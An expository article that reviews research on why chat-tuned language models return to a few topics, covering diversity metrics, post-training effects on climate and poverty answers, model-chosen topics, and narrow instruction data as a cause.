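# Why chat-tuned language models return to a few topics: explanations from training and from prompts

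## What thematic narrowing means and how it is measured

Thematic narrowing is a fall in the range of topics, settings or ideas that a language model produces, or a concentration of its output on a few of them. It is clearest with underspecified prompts, which leave the topic open, such as "Write a story." Although these prompts have many acceptable answers, language models tuned for chat, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, tend to return to a few.

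One well-studied prompt is "Write a metaphor about time". Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models and described two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this with 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used a language model to label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. Sculptors, pickpockets and weavers each appeared in between 13% and 19% (some answers made several comparisons), and many other images appeared less often. Schaeffer and colleagues reject the description of two clusters, but they do not dispute that the answers are concentrated. In answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues shared with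 them, a river appeared in 90.2%.

### How developers make a chat model

Developers build a chat-tuned model in stages, and any stage could narrow its output. Most companies keep the details private, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data and checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from every stage of building its Olmo 3 family (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

Training first produces a base model, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It learns to do this during pretraining, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. A shorter phase called midtraining follows, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. A base model given the opening of a story will continue it, but it has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant.

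Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses to instructions. Preference tuning comes next and teaches the model to favour responses that people or other models rated higher. For this stage, Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without a separate model to score them. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds of answer that earned more. If a program checks the answer and gives the reward, as with a sum or a piece of code, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

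The post-training data are small next to the pretraining data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, was trained on about 2.3 million SFT examples, all generated by two other models, then on about 200,000 preference pairs and about 105,000 reinforcement-learning prompts.

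When somebody uses the finished model, the software wraps the user's message in a chat template, a set of role markers and special tokens, which may affect how varied the answers are. The model then produces its answer by sampling one token at a time. It gives every possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, the split becomes 75% to 25% at a temperature of 2 and about 99% to 1% at 0.5. A second setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* at 0.9, the least likely tokens, which together hold at most a tenth of the probability, cannot be chosen.

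These settings affect any measurement of variety, so a fair comparison between models has to hold them fixed. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every Olmo checkpoint at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended value for the base model is 1.0. A user can't simply raise the temperature until the topics vary enough, because it applies equally to every token, and high values tend to produce incoherent text.

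### Four meanings of "low diversity"

Researchers use "low diversity" for at least four things. A model may repeat itself in answer to one prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) measures this as the percentage of a model's ideas that duplicate its own earlier ones. A model may also cover few topics across many prompts, as it would if its stories, poems and business plans all featured lighthouses. Different models may resemble one another. For example, two of the Qwen models that Jiang and colleagues tested wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. Finally, a single text may reuse the same few words. Researchers commonly measure this with the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words.

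Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for another. A model might answer every request for a story with the same lighthouse and every request for a poem with the same desert. It would repeat itself completely on each prompt, yet it could cover as many topics as there are prompts. Two models that each return to a different topic would both be narrow, but their outputs would differ from each other. A model can also use a rich vocabulary while writing many stories about the same lighthouse.

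In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) define variation among responses to one prompt separately from variation across many prompts. For book reviews, they measure how much sentiment and topic vary among several reviews of the same book, and separately identify which topics dominate across the reviews of all 742 books in their sample.

Pooling answers from several models again mixes up the different meanings of narrowing. In the time-metaphor data, the rare metaphors come largely from 5 of the 15 models, which often listed several metaphors in one answer. The pooled figure therefore doesn't show how varied any one model's answers are.

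### Counting topics

The most direct measure starts by assigning each output to a topic. If *p*ᵢ is the share of outputs on topic *i*, the topic entropy is

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Entropy (H) is zero when every output falls on one topic, and it rises as outputs spread more evenly over more topics. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* applies this measure to the categories of ideas that each model produces. Entropy values are hard for most readers to interpret, so it helps to take their exponential, as ecologists do to calculate the effective number of species. This gives the effective number of topics, exp(H), which is the number of equally common topics that would have the same entropy. An entropy of 1.39, for example, corresponds to about four equally common topics.

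| Shares of the topics | Entropy | Effective number of topics |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| 50%, 50% | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.59 | 1.8 |

All four topics still appear in the last row, but the output is slightly less varied than an even split between two. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar distribution when they kept only the 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor for time. The river made up 85.1% of those answers, and the effective number of images was 1.86. As the table shows, a value near two can come from two equal topics or from one dominant topic and several rare ones, so they also report the largest share.

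The result depends on how the researcher counts. With the menus included, the effective number for the same experiment is 6.23, more than three times as high as without them, and 26 of the 37 images occur only in menus. The list of topics also matters, because splitting "river" into "river" and "stream" would raise the effective number even if the answers stayed the same. Sample size limits the effective number too, so ten reviews of a book cannot yield one above ten.

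### Measuring distance in meaning

Embeddings make it possible to measure diversity without a list of topics. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance, and the average distance over all pairs of outputs is the most common embedding-based measure of diversity.

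Jiang and colleagues found that the average similarity among one model's answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, whereas randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Part of this gap arises because answers to the same prompt share a subject, a language and a rough length, even when they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The same-prompt pairs that Jiang and colleagues reported exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. They were therefore more similar than pairs expressing different ideas, but by far less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

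Average distance also changes little as topics are added beyond the first few. For *k* equally common and completely unrelated topics, it is about 1 − 1/*k*, which is 0.50 for two topics, 0.75 for four and 0.88 for eight. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) proposed a measure that doubles when the number of topics doubles. The calculation begins with a table of the similarity between every pair of the *n* outputs. Dividing the table by *n* gives a matrix whose eigenvalues are never negative and add up to one, so they behave like topic shares. The Vendi score is the exponential of the entropy of these eigenvalues. It equals 1 if all outputs are identical and *n* if they are all completely dissimilar.

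If outputs on the same topic had a similarity of exactly 1 and outputs on different topics had a similarity of 0, the Vendi score would equal the effective number of topics, which is 4.0 and 1.8 for the two four-topic cases in the table. Real embeddings don't separate topics this cleanly, so a Vendi score computed from them is not a count of topics. For example, two texts with a similarity of 0.7 have a score of about 1.5, even if one is about a river and the other is about a thief.

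Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 such measures on collections of known diversity. They varied one property at a time and checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. The properties were the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them, and how different the categories were from each other. Average pairwise distance did only about half as well on sentences from Wikipedia as on simulated data. The Vendi score did better and graph entropy did best, but no measure ranked the collections correctly in every test, and some results changed with the choice of embedding model. A small difference in embedding diversity between two chat models is therefore weak evidence that one model's output is more diverse.

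Measures based on wording and measures based on meaning can give opposite results. Karouzos and colleagues compared both on WritingPrompts, a collection of prompts for short stories. From the Olmo 3 base model to the final Think model, a score for the variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, which suggests more varied stories, but the average embedding distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20, which suggests more similar ones. A classifier that judges whether texts contradict each other still rated the stories as logically distinct, so they had moved closer in meaning without becoming rewordings of a single story.

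### The choice of baseline

Narrowing is a comparison, and the answer depends on what the researcher compares the model with. Three baselines are in use.

The base model is the natural comparison for measuring the effects of post-training, since the chat model started from its weights. But base models produce more irrelevant and low-quality text, which counts as diversity under most measures. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) addresses this by extracting relevant keywords from 50 outputs per prompt and measuring only the diversity of those keywords. A base model's training can also include instruction data. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately added such data to Olmo 3's midtraining mix, and a comparison with the base model would miss any narrowing it had already caused.

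Wu and colleagues use the training data instead. They say a model shows "generative monoculture" if its outputs vary less, on some chosen attribute, than the human-written source data for the same task. They compared human reviews from Goodreads with model-written reviews of the same books. On a sentiment scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), the average for each book's human reviews ranged over the whole scale, while the averages for Llama-2-chat, a chat model from Meta, were mostly above 0.85. Because developers rarely disclose their training data, Wu and colleagues had to assume that it included the Goodreads reviews.

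Studies often lack a comparison with fresh human answers to the same prompts, the comparison that matters most for the worry that models will make writing and thinking more uniform. Jiang and colleagues collected no human metaphors for time. The river is one of the oldest, going back to Heraclitus, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a crowd of people might favour it too. They ran a small pilot with human volunteers on three prompts, but set it aside because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The river's 80.5% share therefore shows that the models' answers are concentrated, but not that they are narrower than people's.

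Even a real fall in variety may be an improvement if the lost variety came from faulty outputs. Wu and colleagues found that the code models wrote was narrower than human code partly because more of it was correct and efficient. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts only differences among outputs of sufficient quality. A Llama 3.1 base model looked the most diverse by embedding distance, although very few of its programs ran. Under this measure, preference-tuned models were more diverse than base and SFT models in both programming and creative writing. Their valid programs were less varied, but they produced so many more of them that the total variety was greater.

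Karouzos and colleagues separate the removal of errors from a loss of diversity among correct outputs by measuring embedding distance among all 16 outputs for a prompt, then among only the correct ones. If the fall in diversity disappears when only correct outputs count, training just removed errors. Among correct outputs, 83% of the fall remained on a test of following precise instructions, and 38% remained on a set of short programming problems. This method does not extend to creative writing because no program can mark a story correct. The evidence there shows a trade-off between quality and diversity. A judge model preferred the stories of the final Olmo 3 Think and Instruct models to those of the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, but the Vendi score for 16 stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

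## Which topics gain and lose ground after training

Diversity scores measure how much a model's output has narrowed, but not which topics it has lost. The average embedding distance might fall by the same amount whether tuned models stopped repeating conspiracy theories or stopped mentioning politics. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin asked base and post-trained models for solutions to climate change and estimated how post-training changed the odds that an answer would mention each of 48 topics.

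### Climate solutions before and after post-training

Peter and colleagues tested a base model and a post-trained model, each with roughly 8 billion parameters, from each of eight families: Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Llama 3, Olmo 3, Mistral and Apertus. They also tested larger post-trained models with 27 to 80 billion parameters. They combined four adjectives, four nouns and four goals to produce 64 paraphrases of one question, such as "In a sentence, describe the best concrete solution to survive climate change." Each model answered each paraphrase 50 times, for a total of 3,200 answers per model. The base models received a sentence to complete rather than an instruction, so they differed from the post-trained models in prompt wording as well as training.

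Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then extracted the key terms from every answer. It found 94% of the terms that the researchers had marked by hand in a sample of 195 answers. The researchers grouped 12,000 of the terms by embedding, corrected the groups by hand and gave each group a topic label. They gave each remaining term the most common label among its 20 nearest labelled neighbours if at least 30% of those neighbours shared it. This rule gave a topic to 97.5% of the terms, and the researchers discarded the rest. Nearly nine in ten of the new labels were right in a manual check. The study measures how often each topic comes up, and the shares don't add up to 100% because one answer can mention several topics.

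For each topic, Peter and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model. If *p* is the probability that an answer mentions the topic, the model is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α + β + γ + δ

The left side is the log-odds of a mention. The constant α is the log-odds for a small base model, and β is the change for a post-trained model, with one value for small models and another for large ones. The terms γ and δ account for model families and question wordings that favour a topic regardless of post-training. Families can start from different levels, but β is the same for every family at a given model size. An average shift towards a topic therefore doesn't show that every family moved that way.

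Renewable energy gained the most ground after post-training, and both it and energy efficiency came close to appearing in every answer. Nuclear energy, alternative economic systems, and socio-political approaches, whose most frequent terms were "collective action", "systemic change" and "political will", clearly lost ground. In one pair of answers, the Gemma 2 base model generated a call for a transformation of society that would treat climate change as a matter of social and economic justice, while its post-trained version generated recommendations for renewable energy and carbon capture.

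More focused answers could explain some of the gains. Base models often drift away from the question, so a topic may come up more often after post-training because more of the answers stay on climate solutions. The losses are harder to explain this way, because better focus should make every relevant topic come up more often.

Peter and colleagues interpret the pattern as a preference for technical fixes over social and political change. Their categories support this only in part. The most frequent terms under "alternative economic system" include "green finance" and "basic income", so a fall in that category could mean less talk of green investment or less criticism of capitalism. Governance, state-led action and carbon pricing are separate topics, so the models may still have mentioned politics.

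The post-trained Olmo 3 model also once misread "the best concrete solution" in a prompt as referring to the building material, and recommended a reinforced concrete structure. Material science, one of the 48 topics, has "low-carbon concrete" and "fly ash" among its most frequent terms, which suggests that this misreading happened more than once.

### What a log-odds ratio of 3.8 means

The log-odds of renewable energy appearing were 3.8 higher in the large post-trained models than in the small base models, so its odds were about 45 times as high (exp(3.8) ≈ 44.7). Peter and colleagues describe the topic as about 45 times more likely to appear, which treats odds as probabilities. A topic in 30% of answers can't become 45 times as probable, because its share would exceed 100%.

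The new probability is found by converting the old one to odds, multiplying, and converting back. A topic that appears in 2% of answers has odds of 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. Multiplying by 44.7 gives odds of about 0.91, which is a probability of 0.91/1.91, or about 48%. By the same calculation, a topic that starts at 30% rises to about 95%.

| Share before | Share after | Increase in probability |
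|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.3% | 43-fold |
| 2% | 48% | 24-fold |
| 10% | 83% | 8-fold |
| 30% | 95% | 3-fold |
| 60% | 99% | 1.6-fold |

A topic can become about 45 times as probable only if it almost never appeared before training. Renewable energy is such an obvious answer that it probably appeared much more often than that, but its increase could still be large. If it rose from 30% to 95%, for example, almost every reader would see it.

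The rarer a topic is, the closer the change in its probability is to the change in its odds. Nuclear energy had a log-odds ratio of about −2.0, which means its odds fell by a factor of about 7.4. A topic that started at 20% would fall to 3.3%, a sixfold drop in probability, while one that started at 50% would fall to 12%, a fourfold drop. These conversions all apply to a given model family and wording of the question. Pooled across all families and wordings, the odds would usually change by a smaller factor.

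The 3.8 figure also combines the effects of post-training and model size, because it compares a large tuned model with a small base model. Peter and colleagues could not separate the two effects because their study included no large base models. Some of the large models also belong to a later generation. The Mistral comparison is between the 7-billion-parameter base model and Mistral Medium 3.1, and the Llama comparison is between the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Comparing small base models with small tuned models is a cleaner test of post-training, and renewable energy was promoted there too.

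### Nuclear energy and other exceptions

Peter and colleagues put the same questions to four inexpensive, fast models that large developers offered in early 2026: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. These models mostly followed the pattern of the smaller tuned models, often in a more extreme form. A topic tended to appear in nearly all of a model's answers to a prompt or in none. The newer models clearly differed from the older tuned models on nuclear energy, which they mentioned much more often. They also recommended carbon pricing more often.

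Post-training therefore does not always make nuclear energy a less frequent topic. Whatever reduced it in the eight open families was either absent in the newer models or outweighed by an opposing influence. These data cannot distinguish between the two explanations because the developers of Claude, GPT and Grok do not release the base models.

Two other tests changed the topics but left some of them neglected. In the first, the researchers asked the four newer models to list 15 ideas, make them bolder and more distinct, and then answer the original question. Renewable energy and energy efficiency became less dominant, but socio-political approaches and alternative economic systems still rarely appeared, and clean transport appeared less often. The second test used ClimateGPT, a 13-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned for climate questions. Its topics were closer to those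 of the base models, although it too neglected alternative economic systems. Peter and colleagues take this as support for using many specialised models rather than a few general ones. One specialised model is weak evidence for that, but it shows that fine-tuning need not narrow the topics as much as it did in the general-purpose chat models.

### The same test on poverty and homelessness

To check whether the narrowing was specific to climate change, Peter and colleagues asked the eight base models and large post-trained models about solutions to poverty and homelessness. They again used 64 paraphrases and 50 answers to each, and the key terms formed 64 topics. The average embedding distance between the terms fell from 0.71 in the base models to 0.59 in the post-trained ones.

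| Topic | Log-odds ratio | A 10% share would become |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | 3.3 | 75% |
| Reskilling | 2.4 | 55% |
| Landlordship reform | −3.1 | 0.5% |
| Pension reform | −3.3 | 0.4% |

The last column applies the conversion from the previous table to a hypothetical topic that started at 10%. These figures also combine the effects of post-training and model size, because the experiment included no small tuned models.

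The direction of the change is less clear here than for climate change. Universal basic income, an ambitious political reform, gained more than reskilling, the kind of practical measure that a bias towards technical fixes would favour. Peter and colleagues suggest instead that the tuned models favour policies that raise incomes over policies that change the supply of housing. Pension reform lost ground, which does not fit this explanation well. A simpler reading is that tuned models favour the best-known answer to each question, such as solar power for the climate and a basic income for poverty. The study did not measure how well known the topics were, so this is a conjecture.

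### Topic choice on open prompts

Open-ended questions about climate policy still fix the subject. The prompts in *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) let the model choose a subject within a category. One was "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting," and the other seven asked for a sport, a chemical element, an art form, a technology, a historical figure, a philosopher and an invention. Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers to each prompt from a base model and its instruction-tuned version, at a temperature of 1, and recorded the topic of each answer.

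For all eight prompts, the tuned model's 50 answers covered fewer different topics, and a larger share of them were on the most common topic. Eight prompts is a small sample, but the result did not depend on an embedding model or a long list of disputed categories, since it is usually obvious whether an answer is about pizza or haggis.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested whether the tuned model settles on a topic before it writes anything. They took the first few words of its answer to a specific request, such as "Haggis is" in reply to "Describe haggis", and placed them at the start of its answer to the open request for a food. The model then had to continue on a topic it had not chosen. For all eight subjects, its next-token entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about each following word, was higher than when the same words followed the specific request. In the base model, the forced opening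 had the opposite effect, possibly because it narrowed the range of possible continuations.

In a further experiment, Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B whether someone else had written the start of its answer. While it was answering, they replaced its stored internal representation of the open request with that of a specific one, such as "Describe haggis". If the model had freely written about some other food, this swap could make it report, wrongly, that someone else had written its opening. They could produce this error for all eight subjects, and they take this as evidence that the model stores its intended topic while reading the prompt and later compares the answer with it. A simpler explanation is that the model could have detected that an answer about pizza, for example, doesn't fit a request to describe haggis, without having stored any intention.

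The forced openings are better evidence of an early choice, because haggis is an acceptable answer to a request for a food. Even so, the higher entropy might partly reflect how unusual the supplied topic was. The best-supported finding is that the tuned model's choice was more predictable than the base model's, regardless of when it made that choice.

### What models write about when they can choose anything

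In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models from 10 developers no subject, only the instruction "Write about anything you want" in any format and style. Each model wrote 20 pieces. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the 20 models tested, labelled the tone and main theme of each piece.

Of the 400 pieces, 336 (84%) were labelled "contemplative". The next most common tones were "whimsical" (19 pieces) and "lyrical" (17). The most common themes were memory (38) and attention (28), and silence, stillness, imperfection and the ordinary also came up often. The models rarely wrote anything informative or instructive, although that is most of what users ask them for.

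The pieces varied much less in tone than in theme. Memory was the theme of only 9.5% of them, whereas a river appeared in 80.5% of the time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected. The theme counts also depend on whether the labelling model merged similar labels, such as silence and stillness. Like the totals for the time metaphors, they are pooled across models, so they don't show how varied any one model's output was.

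The same tendency appeared when the models had to choose between two questions and answer one. Wang and colleagues had a language model write 20 questions that might have prompted free essays, and paired these with real questions from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the essay-based questions to all nine categories of real ones. But models that return to memory and silence in essays do not necessarily do so in other tasks. The models resembled each other less when they received "some free time" with a terminal and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical visualisations, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

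Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are "emergent", meaning that training objectives don't readily explain them. Developers have no obvious reason to reward essays about silence, but the training examples or the raters could have favoured a reflective style without anyone intending it. A base model given the same freedom might also have written about memory, and people invited to write about anything might well turn reflective too. The study included no base models, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and no human writers, so the essays are evidence that the models return to a few topics but don't identify the cause.

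*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2025), by Murthy, Ullman and Hu, compares models with people on conceptual diversity, which is how much individuals differ in the way they understand the same concepts. Models simulated groups of people, and the study compared these groups with human data, for example on which colours people associate with particular words. No model matched the diversity of the human participants, and models aligned with preference data were generally less diverse than counterparts that had only been instruction-tuned. Like the other comparisons, this one points to a loss of diversity after pretraining, but its tasks did not ask models to choose a topic.

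### Whether narrowing begins before post-training

A comparison with a base model misses any narrowing that pretraining has already caused. Peter and colleagues assume that pretraining causes some, so they call their estimates conservative.

In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) tested this on OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, three model families with public training data. They had the models continue openings of three to five tokens from the training text for another two to four tokens, then compared the results with the original continuations.

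Each opening usually has only one real continuation, so the variety of continuations for a single opening can't be measured directly. Wu and Farnia calculated a conditional entropy, H(Y|X) = H(X,Y) − H(X), where X is the opening and Y is the continuation. The entropy of the pairs includes the variety of the openings, and subtracting H(X) removes it. They computed both terms from embeddings, as in the Vendi score. The exponential of H(Y|X) is roughly an effective number of distinguishable continuations.

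| Model | Training text | Plain sampling | Top-p of 0.9 | Always the likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 338.6 | 297.3 | 287.3 | 218.9 |
| Pythia | 262.6 | 241.8 | 232.2 | 176.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 260.0 | 238.5 | 229.6 | 179.4 |

Under plain sampling, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged, the score was between 8% and 12% below that of the training text. It was about a third lower when the model always chose the most likely token, so changing the sampling method lowered the score by more than the gap that remained after pretraining. With longer openings and continuations, the gap under plain sampling ranged from 1.5% to 11% and was smallest when the opening was long and the continuation short. Wu and Farnia also counted the semantic categories in the continuations, which is the closest they came to counting topics, and found the same ordering, with the training text the most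 varied.

Zucchet and Linderman (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*. They showed mathematically that a fully pretrained model should spread its probability more widely than its training data do. Pretraining minimises a loss, the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. At the end of training, no small change to the model reduces this loss. This includes multiplying all the token scores by the same factor, which is equivalent to changing the temperature. If the model were overconfident on average, a higher temperature would reduce the loss, so training would not be complete.

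It follows that the model's average entropy equals its loss. The loss is also equal to the entropy of the data plus a term that measures the mismatch between the model and the data, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

H(model) = loss = H(data) + KL(data ‖ model)

The divergence is never negative, so the model's entropy can't be lower than that of the data. Real training runs usually stop before the loss reaches its minimum, but Zucchet and Linderman found that entropy and loss matched closely in pretrained OLMo 2 models of several sizes and in the Pythia models. They conclude that pretrained models err by giving some probability to implausible tokens, rather than by giving too much to the likely ones.

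The two findings can both be true because Zucchet and Linderman examined the models' next-token probabilities on real training text, while Wu and Farnia compared the meanings of text the models wrote. A model could be too uncertain about the next word at most points and still express fewer distinct meanings, for example if it replaced unusual names and details with common ones. Neither team tested this explanation. Gradual drift as the model reads its own output is a less likely cause, because Wu and Farnia found the gap even in continuations of two to four tokens.

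Neither result shows whether base models already favour certain topics. A fragment of a few tokens seldom has a topic, and the longest continuations that Wu and Farnia tested were 64 tokens, much shorter than a story. If pretraining does narrow the output, the effect seems modest compared with that of later training. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Vendi score for stories fell by about 60% from the Olmo 3 base model to the final Think model, compared with the 8% to 12% gap here, although the two scores are not on the same scale. The book-review comparison by Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran used human text as its baseline, so any narrowing it found could have come from either pretraining or later training.

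Zucchet and Linderman also found that supervised fine-tuning lowered OLMo 2's entropy on both the pretraining text and the instruction data, even though this stage minimises the same kind of loss as pretraining. They attribute the fall to the instruction data, which are much more predictable than ordinary text.

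## Narrow instruction data

If most of the example responses (demonstrations) to story requests in the SFT data are about the same few subjects, the model learns to write about those subjects as well as to respond like an assistant. This is the simplest explanation of thematic narrowing, and it follows from the loss that SFT minimises.

### How a model copies the topics of its examples

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining but counts only the tokens of the response. Added up over a whole response, the loss is −ln of the probability that the model gives to that response. This probability is the chance of picking the topic multiplied by the chance of writing that particular text on it, so the loss splits into a topic part and a text part. For one kind of prompt, let *p*ᵢ be the share of demonstrations on topic *i* and *q*ᵢ the probability that the model writes about it. The average topic part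 is

−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ = H(*p*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

As in pretraining, the loss is the entropy of the data plus the divergence of the model from the data, which here is Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ). Training cannot change the entropy, and the divergence is zero only when every *q*ᵢ equals *p*ᵢ, so the loss is lowest when the model's topic shares match those of its demonstrations.

Suppose the instruction data contains 1,000 demonstrations for the prompt "Write a story". Of these stories, 600 are set in an enchanted forest, 250 follow a lost pet, 100 describe a voyage in space and 50 describe a family quarrel. Before fine-tuning, the model writes about all four equally often.

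| Model | Forest, pet, space, quarrel | Topic loss | Effective number of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| Exact copy of the data | 60%, 25%, 10%, 5% | 1.03 | 2.8 |
| Exaggerated copy | 90%, 5%, 3%, 2% | 1.36 | 1.5 |

The exaggerated copy does almost as badly as the original model because it gives too little probability to the 400 stories set elsewhere. SFT can make a model as narrow as its data, but the model that best fits the data is no narrower than that. Copying alone therefore can't explain why a theme is much more common in a model's stories than in its demonstrations. This applies to lighthouse stories, which make up only a small share of training data.

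The relevant topic shares are those within each kind of prompt, because a dataset can cover law, cooking and chemistry while all its stories are set in forests. The dataset may not contain the exact prompt "Write a story", in which case the model has to generalise from similar requests.

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's topics follow those of its training data. They drew training sets of about 200,000 stories each from SimpleStories, a collection of two million short stories generated by GPT-4o-mini. One set covered 5 topics in equal shares, another 14 and another 48. They fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on each set and had another language model label the topics of the resulting stories. The fewer topics the training set contained, the lower the entropy of the output. The same happened when they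 varied the author's persona, such as a poet or a pedant.

Because the training method and the number of stories stayed the same, this is good evidence that narrow data cause narrow output. It is harder to say how much narrow data contribute to the narrowing in ordinary chat models, because real instruction sets mix stories with many other tasks. For example, Tülu 3, a public set of 939,344 examples, includes more than 64,000 mathematics problems and 100,000 examples about safety.

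### Prompts, authors and single answers

Instruction data can be narrow because the prompts cover few topics. If most story requests in a dataset ask for a fairy tale, a model might answer "Write a story" with a fairy tale too, even though every response in the dataset followed its prompt. Several datasets can share this bias when they use the same prompts. According to *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025), good prompts are harder to collect than responses, so developers commonly reuse existing prompts and generate new responses to them.

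Even when the prompts are varied, the responses may come from only a few authors. This is a particular concern with synthetic data, where one language model, the teacher, writes the demonstrations for another, the student. If a teacher's stories have the topic shares in the example above, any student that fits them perfectly will have the same shares, whatever its base model wrote about before. Two such students would pick the same topic 43.5% of the time (0.6² + 0.25² + 0.1² + 0.05²), compared with 25% for two models that spread their stories evenly across the four topics. Developers who never exchange models could therefore end up with the same themes by using the same teacher or the same public dataset.

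Adding a second teacher increases variety only if its most common topics differ from the first's. If the first teacher's stories were mixed equally with those of a teacher whose topic shares run in the opposite order, with 60% of its stories about family quarrels, the effective number of topics would rise from 2.8 to 3.8. A second teacher that also wrote most often about forests would add little. A training set made from the time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues pooled from 15 models would still consist mostly of river metaphors.

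In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) varied the source of the answers in the training data while keeping the prompts and training method the same. They started with Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 questions with human-written answers, and collected two more sets of answers to its prompts, one from a Llama 3.1 model alone and one from a group of four models. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on each set. Their main measure was the perplexity of each fine-tuned model's output, calculated with the original Llama model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it is 1 for perfectly predictable text.

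| Author of the training answers | Perplexity of the 8-billion-parameter model's output |
|---|---|
| No further training | 1.30 |
| One Llama model | 1.26 |
| Four models | 1.38 |
| People | 2.68 |

Models trained on a single teacher produced the most predictable output, and models trained on human answers produced by far the least predictable. Training on four teachers also left the model better at predicting human text than training on one. But the single teacher was always a Llama model, like the students, so their predictable output could reflect that resemblance as much as the number of teachers. Perplexity also doesn't measure how many topics a model writes about. And because all the students were Llama models, the experiment could not test whether a shared teacher makes different model families converge.

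A dataset with many authors can still lack variety if it pairs each prompt with one response. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Escaping the Mode Lottery* that this exposes a model to only one of many acceptable answers to each prompt. In the example above, ten randomly drawn demonstrations would include no family quarrel 60% of the time, while a hundred would include none less than 1% of the time. Many similar prompts with one response each can therefore substitute for several responses to one prompt.

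Amin and colleagues express this as a variance. With *N* prompts and *K* responses to each, the variance of the measured loss is

*V*(prompts)/*N* + *V*(responses)/(*NK*)

Here *V*(prompts) measures how much the average loss differs between prompts, and *V*(responses) measures how much the loss differs among responses to the same prompt. Extra responses shrink only the second term, so they help most when acceptable answers to a prompt differ widely. Using two responses per prompt instead of one reduced the loss on unseen responses by 10.1% for a set of programming-contest problems, where *V*(responses) was slightly larger than *V*(prompts). The reduction was only 1.8% for a dialogue set, where *V*(responses) was about an eighth of *V*(prompts).

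The extra responses also gave the models more text to learn from. In a smaller experiment, Amin and colleagues compared training sets with the same number of prompt–response pairs. With a single pair, the loss was 1.691. Four paraphrases of a prompt with four distinct responses reduced it to 1.616, and four paraphrases with near-duplicate responses reduced it to 1.630. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore did not require distinct responses. None of these experiments counted topics.

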